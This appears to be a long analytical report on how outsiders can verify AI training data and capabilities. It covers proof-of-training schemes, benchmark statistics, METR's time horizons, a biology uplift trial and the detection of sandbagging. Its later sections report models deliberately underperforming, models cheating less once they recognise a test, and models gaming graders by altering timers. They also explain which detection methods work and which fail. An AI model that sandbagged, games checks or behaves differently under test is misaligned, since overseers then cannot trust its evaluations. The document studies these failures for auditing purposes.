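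California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to provide a high-level summary of their training datasets. They have to state the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, when the data was collected, and whether it includes copyrighted, licensed or personal material. For almost any large language model, the answer to the copyright question is yes, and the developer can give that answer without identifying any of the works.

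Both laws also rely on the developer's own account. Outsiders cannot confirm from a published summary that the model was trained on the data described.

### Proving what a model trained on

Some researchers want developers to prove it. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a scheme in which a trusted auditor replays parts of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used between them.
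2. It publishes hashes of these records, so that it can't change them later without being caught.
3. The auditor picks some intervals, loads the weights from the start of each one, and trains on the recorded data.
4. The auditor checks whether the result is close enough to the developer's next saved weights.

The auditor can also use memorization. A model usually predicts data it has just seen a little better than older data, so saved weights are suspicious if they lack this pattern for the data the training record lists as most recent.

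Replaying 1% of a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million, and the auditor needs the data, the weights and similar hardware. Storing copies of the model saved during training adds to the cost. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand copies need about two petabytes, not counting the other data required to resume training.

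Replay is better at exposing large lies than small ones. Suppose the developer leaves one novel out of the records for one of 1,000 intervals. An auditor who replays 50 intervals has a 5% chance of choosing the right one. Even then, chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences in the weights, and the novel's effect may be too small to notice. Attackers have exploited this tolerance to forge records that passed the checks of an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning. Choi and colleagues tested their method on small models, and nobody has shown that it would work against a developer of a leading model who is determined to cheat.

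With a cryptographic proof, the auditor does not need to replay the training. The developer commits to a dataset and proves that training on it produces the model's weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the auditor learns nothing else about the data. However, these proofs take a very long time to compute. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger.

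Either kind of proof covers only the recorded run. The auditor also has to confirm that the run started from random weights, since the developer could have begun with a model already trained on the novel. If the developer trained on a paraphrase of the novel, the proof would still be valid, but searching the data for the author's sentences would find nothing.

### Searching open datasets

None of this is necessary if the developer publishes the training data, as AI2 does for OLMo. Anyone can then search the data for a passage. Searching for several distinctive sentences from different chapters works best, because a scanning error in one sentence would prevent an exact match.

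AI2's OLMoTrace takes an answer from OLMo, finds the longest stretches that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. An index built in advance lets it search trillions of tokens within seconds. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model got the answer from that document. The same words may appear in hundreds of other documents, or the model may have put together a common phrase by itself.

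Open training data also makes extraction research more reliable, because researchers can look up whether a model trained on a passage. For GPT-4.1 or Claude, whose training data isn't public, outsiders have to infer this from the length of the match between the passage and the model's output.

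## Measuring capabilities through test scores

To learn whether a model can find a security flaw or repair a large program, an outsider has to set it such tasks and count its successes. Outsiders can't work this out from the training data, even when all of it is public, as it is for AI2's OLMo. The count depends partly on the tester's choices, such as which tools the model gets and when to stop a run, so two competent testers can get very different results from the same model.

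### One evaluation from start to finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it tests a new one:

1. METR starts from a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear success criteria that software can check. For most tasks, it has paid skilled professionals to attempt them and recorded their times.
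2. It connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the result of each action back to it.
3. It tries the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, such as a broken connection.
4. It runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. A run ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time.
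5. It looks for runs in which the model cheated, checks whether the token limit was too low, and corrects the scores.
6. It fits a curve to the scores and publishes the result.

This usually takes one to two weeks or more, and choices at nearly every step can change the result. In the third step, a capable model can fail because a poor scaffold leaves it unable to open a file. METR tunes the scaffold on separate tasks, since tuning it on the test set would make the score partly reflect the tuning.

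Models are also sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, which can be difficult in itself. A model that solves a problem but gets the format wrong may score zero.

The way a test is graded can raise or lower the score. A model asked to speed up a program might alter the timer instead, and an automatic grader would count that as a success. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Stricter standards can lower scores. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when software checked only the specified criteria.

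There is no simple way to check some answers, such as essays, so testers often use another language model as the judge. About 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did this at least partly. The judge can have its own biases. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a statistical framework for checking these judges, listed in its *Science of Evaluations* series.

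### Elicitation and the computing budget

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools, more computing time and sometimes further training. Computing time has a large measured effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests of the same models with different token limits per task.

AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that one recent model would complete 80% of the time. The estimate was around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and around four hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

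A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore rules out success on many long tasks. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours to break into, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

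Larger token budgets also change comparisons between models. In AISI's earlier tests, published in March 2026, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. In the later work, progress over the previous year looked about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A regulator relying on the smaller budget would have underestimated what the models could do and how quickly they were improving.

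Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

### What a failure shows

Success on a test shows ability unless the model guessed, cheated or remembered the answer, but failure may only reflect an unclear prompt, poor tools or a small budget. The model may also have failed on purpose.

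A model may also fail every attempt at a task by chance. If it has a 39% chance of completing the task on each attempt, it will still fail six times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. Six failures out of six is the most that METR's standard procedure can record, and that result doesn't rule out a success rate of more than one in three.

AISI raises the budget step by step and plots the score against it. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has levelled off, the tester has better reason to think the model has reached its limit with those prompts and tools, although a different scaffold might raise the score further.

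### Several attempts at the same task

Testers sometimes give a model several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. They call the result pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 20% chance of solving a task per attempt has a pass@10, the chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A developer could truthfully report either figure, so a score means little unless the reader knows how many attempts it allows.

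Testers can also estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts. If c of n attempts succeeded,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With two successes in six attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 4/20, or 80%.

Testers have to make this calculation for each task and then average the results. Using the average success rate instead can give a badly wrong estimate, because success rates vary between tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its average success rate were 50%, the first formula would predict a pass@10 of 99.9%. But if the tasks it always failed are beyond its ability, the true figure won't rise much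 above two thirds, however many attempts it gets.

The relevant measure depends on how the model is used. An attacker who can test each attempted exploit needs only one that works, so pass@k is the right measure. Someone who asks for tax advice gets one answer and may be unable to check it, so the single-attempt rate matters more. If a company needs an agent to complete ten jobs in a row, and each has a 90% chance of success, all ten will succeed only 35% of the time.

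### The margin of error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or about six points either way. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

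The margin is wider if the questions are related. Suppose the 200 questions come in 20 groups of ten, and each group is about one document. A model that misreads a document will tend to get several of its questions wrong. With groups of size m and a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is √3.7, or 1.9, and the margin becomes about 12 points. Running every question six times reduces the randomness in the model's answers, but the margin stays wide because the test still covers only 20 documents.

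Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions. Suppose a second model gets 75% on the same 200 independent questions, five points more than the first. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the margin of error on that difference is about nine points, so it could easily be due to chance. But the difference depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the second model alone was right on 15 and the first alone on five, the margin is about four points, and the second model is probably better.

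### How scores get inflated

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, can raise a score without any gain in skill. If a model can really solve a share a of the questions and has memorized the answers to a random share c,

score = a + c(1 − a).

A model that can solve half the questions and has memorized a fifth of the answers will score 60%. Tests for contamination often miss it, especially when the developer used the questions late in training. Testing the model on new questions of the same difficulty is more reliable, and one such set showed that GSM8k scores were inflated.

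Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model has already seen that material. METR keeps some of its tasks private. When it tests an open model through another company's service, it requires that company not to keep the data, because a leaked task could end up in later training sets.

Selective reporting can inflate a score even when nobody has seen the questions beforehand. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 70%, on separate sets of 200 questions. By luck alone, the best result would average about 76%. If the developer publishes only that score, readers can't tell that it is the highest of 27.

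*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it privately tested 27 variants in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The ranking's rules let some developers do this and disclose only the results they liked. Meta's variants weren't equally good, so luck wouldn't explain all of the best one's lead, but the private tests gave Meta an advantage over developers who entered one model and accepted its score.

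Outside testers can also leave gaps, though for less suspicious reasons. METR, for example, has limited staff and skips some releases. It warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A test can have a small margin of error and no contamination and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability being tested. For example, GSM8k is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but it uses only school word problems and scores a model by whether its final answer matches exactly. Either choice could make the score a poor measure of that ability.

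Bean and colleagues checked such choices in benchmarks published at six leading AI and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the papers and found weaknesses in almost all of them.

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78% |
| Gives evidence that it measures that ability | 53% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32% |
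| Chooses at least some tasks by random sampling | 17% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks with that name may rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

How benchmark makers collect tasks can also limit what a score means. About 12% of the benchmarks used only material that was easy to get, and another 27% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

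A benchmark whose makers gave no evidence of validity might still be a good test, so these findings don't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. The reviewers also made many judgment calls, and their agreement on a sample of 46 papers was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, someone who reads that a model scored 85% on "reasoning" would need to look at the questions before concluding anything about reasoning.

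### Time horizons

A percentage is also hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the questions are. METR's time horizon converts scores into the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

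where t is the time the task takes a person, s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and s equal to 1 would complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes, so it would be a mistake to compare AISI's 80% figures with METR's better-known 50% figures.

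The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from skilled professionals who were new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest results, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled about every seven months.

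### When the tasks run out

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model completes nearly every task, many different horizons fit the results about equally well. METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), but models soon failed too few of these tasks as well.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, is an example of this problem. METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

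Small choices in the analysis matter more for recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR leaves out failed human attempts. Counting them raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92.

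The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast the horizons grow. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single model's horizon, unless the error differs between short and long tasks.

Equal ratios of human time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that they do. Between two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

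METR's November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task is expensive and slow. The working-week figure is good evidence that the models can do far longer tasks than they could a year earlier, but it is too imprecise to read as exactly 40 hours.

### From clean tasks to real work

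METR's tasks have complete instructions and a clear test of success, which most jobs lack. The November update therefore included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR staff scored the designs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had scored "clearly below the bar". METR still considered none of the designs good enough to use. The update included too few of these tasks to show a trend.

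Other testers have found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated a horizon for real research work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. These were converted from scores on Epoch AI's index, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. The internal tasks also differ from METR's in kind as well as messiness. Still, neither factor seems likely to explain a 30-fold or larger gap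 by itself, and a buyer would be unwise to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can take over a week of an employee's work.

### Trials of people using AI

Some risks depend on how much a model helps a person. A model that answers expert questions about viruses may or may not enable a beginner to do laboratory work. An uplift trial measures this help directly by randomly assigning some people to use AI and others to work without it, then comparing how many in each group succeed.

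*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had unlimited attempts, but nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

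One group of 76 people could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

That difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a very large benefit from those models but not a doubling. By a rough calculation, AI would have had to triple the success rate for a trial of this size to have a good chance of detecting an effect.

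Other measurements point to a modest benefit. With AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

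The trial also shows why high benchmark scores didn't carry over to the laboratory. The models could give clear step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and a beginner can't easily spot such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette better than text does.

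These findings date quickly because they apply to the models and users of one summer. The study came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released much stronger models since. Better models could well avoid the errors in sequences and materials, and people are also getting better at using AI. Manual skill may improve more slowly, since models still can't do the physical lab work. Only a new trial could show how much these changes matter, and developers would probably have replaced the models it tested by the time its results came out.

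## Models that behave differently under test, and what deeper access adds

A model can fail a test for ordinary reasons, such as a poor scaffold or a small token budget, but two other causes of misleading results are harder to rule out. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores lower than it could. The other is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour without any intent to underperform. For example, a model might break fewer rules in what looks like a test than in real work, and so appear safer than it is.

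### Trained models and ordinary ones

Most of the firm evidence on sandbagging comes from models that researchers trained to do it. They fine-tune a model to perform badly unless its input contains a password. If the score rises when they supply the password, the model already had the ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that developers could also cause such behaviour by accident. Training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it, and training that stops a model from openly refusing may leave it underperforming instead.

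There is less evidence from models that were not trained to underperform. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave several models a document stating that a high arithmetic score would lead the developer to remove that ability. Some of the models then gave more wrong answers, though the researchers had designed the scenario to give them a reason to do so. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning and judged strategic underperformance unlikely (*Progress Report*, 2025).

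Evaluation awareness is much better documented in ordinary models. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges. The models can therefore often tell the two apart when asked, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

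A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that behaviour can change too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

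The comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line also disclosed the test, so the result doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 would recognize a test without being told. If the effect is general, though, an honesty test that the model recognizes could badly understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't mention

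The simplest measure counts how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, gives an example. The model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, waiting to be dispensed automatically. In its reasoning, it called this "a classic agentic safety test" and worked out what the correct behaviour would be.

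Anthropic considers this count an underestimate, so it compared three other measures:

1. Probes look for signs of awareness in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, such as one that describes an AI in a simulated test and one that describes an AI in an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two gives a direction v, and new activations a score higher on v · a if they resemble the test prompt more.
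2. A "natural language autoencoder" turns activations into short written explanations. The researchers sampled 300 tokens from each transcript and counted the explanations that mentioned testing.
3. A follow-up question asked the model how likely the transcript was to be a test. This can overestimate awareness, because the question itself prompts the model to look for signs.

Anthropic used three probes and combined them as

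awareness score = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3,

where each z is the number of standard deviations by which a probe's highest reading exceeds its average for real work sessions.

Awareness was high on all three measures in Anthropic's automated audits, in which another AI system puts the model through invented situations. Audits based on real coding sessions produced the least awareness. Their probe scores were similar to those for real work, but their scores on the other two measures were still markedly higher. The measures were only weakly correlated, so they may capture different kinds of awareness or be noisy.

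To see whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the activations linked to it while the model worked. As a control, they repeated the experiment with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the awareness activations modestly increased several kinds of misconduct, so the audits probably made the model look slightly safer than it would be if it didn't recognize them. Anthropic remained fairly confident in its assessment, partly because earlier models had behaved in real use much as its audits predicted.

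Models' awareness of being tested seems to have risen since. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from readings of the model's activations that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour, so readers can't correct the safety results for it.

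An outsider can infer very little from a model's silence about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview's activations suggested awareness of testing in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model stated this awareness clearly mainly in extreme scenarios or ones that hinted at testing.

Suppose a model recognizes half of its tests as tests and says so in a tenth of those. It then doesn't mention being tested in 95% of all tests, and it has recognized 45/95, or 47%, of these. The lack of a mention therefore lowers the chance that the model recognized a given test only from 50% to 47%.

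### Three ways to look for sandbagging

Testers can compare a model's performance on related tasks using only its outputs. If it finds difficult software flaws but misses easy ones, they have reason to look closer. But models that aren't hiding their abilities can also perform unevenly. Taylor and colleagues found that a small Llama model scored 97% at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, counting draws as successes, and that some much larger models did worse.

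A tester who can train the model can fine-tune it on a few correct answers and see whether its score jumps. A few examples can't teach a difficult skill from scratch, so a large rise suggests that the model already had the skill. But a smaller rise may only mean that the examples taught the expected format or a useful method to a model that wasn't deliberately underperforming.

The third approach is to read the model's activations with a deception probe, which works like the probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers build it from activations recorded while the model plays honest and dishonest characters, then apply it during the test. A high score may reflect deception or some other feature of the text.

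### The auditing game

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tried out these methods in a game, which Taylor and colleagues describe. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models were Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, and Oak, which underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges. The other three were benign, although two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages.

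In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign model was. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

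| Model | What it really was | Confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Confidence in sandbagging, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on cybersecurity tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. It wrongly accused all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not one of the benign models.

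The team's one correct verdict in the first phase was that Oak was sandbagging, but they were more confident about the wrong tasks. They were 92% confident that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where it wasn't, and 75% confident about the cybersecurity tasks, where it was. Yew was a copy of the weaker model that the team had as a trusted comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The team found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a model of that size to do better.

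Varying the prompts misled the team the most. Apparently irrelevant prompts sometimes raised a benign model's score as much as a sandbagger's, and Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. The probes worked better, giving Cedar clearly raised deception scores across many tasks. But they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Training worked best. When the team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer from a stronger model, Cedar's scores rose above even those it got with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's cybersecurity tasks, but a later check found that it raised Oak's scores by about 35 percentage points. Training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team kept wrongly accusing it.

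Training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a regulator who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a model, but the gain from training can also overstate how much the model was sandbagging. Oak gained only 13 points on the cybersecurity tasks when the red team supplied its password, far less than it gained from training.

The game was too small to give general error rates. It involved one blue team and ten models, five of them in an easier trial round. In that round the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. Models with a password may also respond to training more readily than models that underperform for other reasons. But a model that writes out its reasoning for scoring low might be easier to catch than these were.

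### What each level of access adds

The blue team could use probes and training only because it had the models' weights. Most outside testers have only outputs. Cen and Alur point out that the same outputs-only audit can be used whatever is inside the model, but testers can seldom tell from outputs alone whether a model can't do a task or won't.

Each deeper level of access adds evidence about whether a model behaves differently under test. Token probabilities can show that a model gave the right answer nearly as much probability as the wrong one it chose. With the weights, a tester can fine-tune the model, read its activations and use automated attacks that are much more efficient than guesswork. Internal records show what the developer trained the model to do and what the developer's own tests found, so an auditor knows where to look.

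Casper and colleagues also object that an auditor who sees only outputs has to test the whole system as one piece. If a filter blocks every dangerous answer, the auditor learns that the filter works but learns little about the model behind it. That gap would matter if someone removed the filter or stole the weights.

Developers restrict access because they can't recall stolen weights, their training methods are valuable to competitors, and supervising outsiders takes staff time, computing power and secure facilities. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through restricted interfaces or on the developer's premises, under contracts that forbid disclosure. This addresses much of the security concern, because nobody takes a copy away, but it raises costs. It also means the public must rely on auditors who can't publish what they saw.

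### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows both the value of deeper access and this limit. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what it received, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing use, benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal forecasts. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

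METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

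Access to internal data changed the estimate, which Mowshowitz notes was about 1.7 before METR included the latest internal models. With released models alone, someone could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration. The internal data also let METR reject faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

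METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public version of the company's August 2026 risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

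According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have described the speed-up more informatively than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, still reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. That may be consistent with METR's November estimate. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, assuming the effects of the different causes add together. Whether a company has reached a threshold of two can therefore depend on a rough guess about how much of the increase AI caused.

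### What readers can verify

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers.

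Readers can check the trend in released models' scores and challenge METR's published analysis. They have to take the scores of unreleased models on trust, and they can't see much of what persuaded METR that the true figure was near two, even though some of its own analyses gave lower figures.

Their confidence therefore depends partly on METR's independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free tokens for the work. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

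The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for more information. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but its agreement isn't independent confirmation, because METR worked from Anthropic's data.

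METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence before, which is another reason to take its judgment seriously. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also judged the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was very low, although it agreed with that conclusion on other grounds.

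### External evaluation under EU rules

METR's access was voluntary. The EU's AI Act lets developers of the most powerful general-purpose models carry out the required risk evaluations themselves. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice for these models, including Anthropic, agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. They also agree to guard against sandbagging in their tests. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for an evaluation, about a third of the time METR spent at Anthropic.

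These commitments concern the risks of a particular model, so they don't clearly require a study of how fast a whole company is progressing. They also don't give outside evaluators a general right to access weights or internal records.

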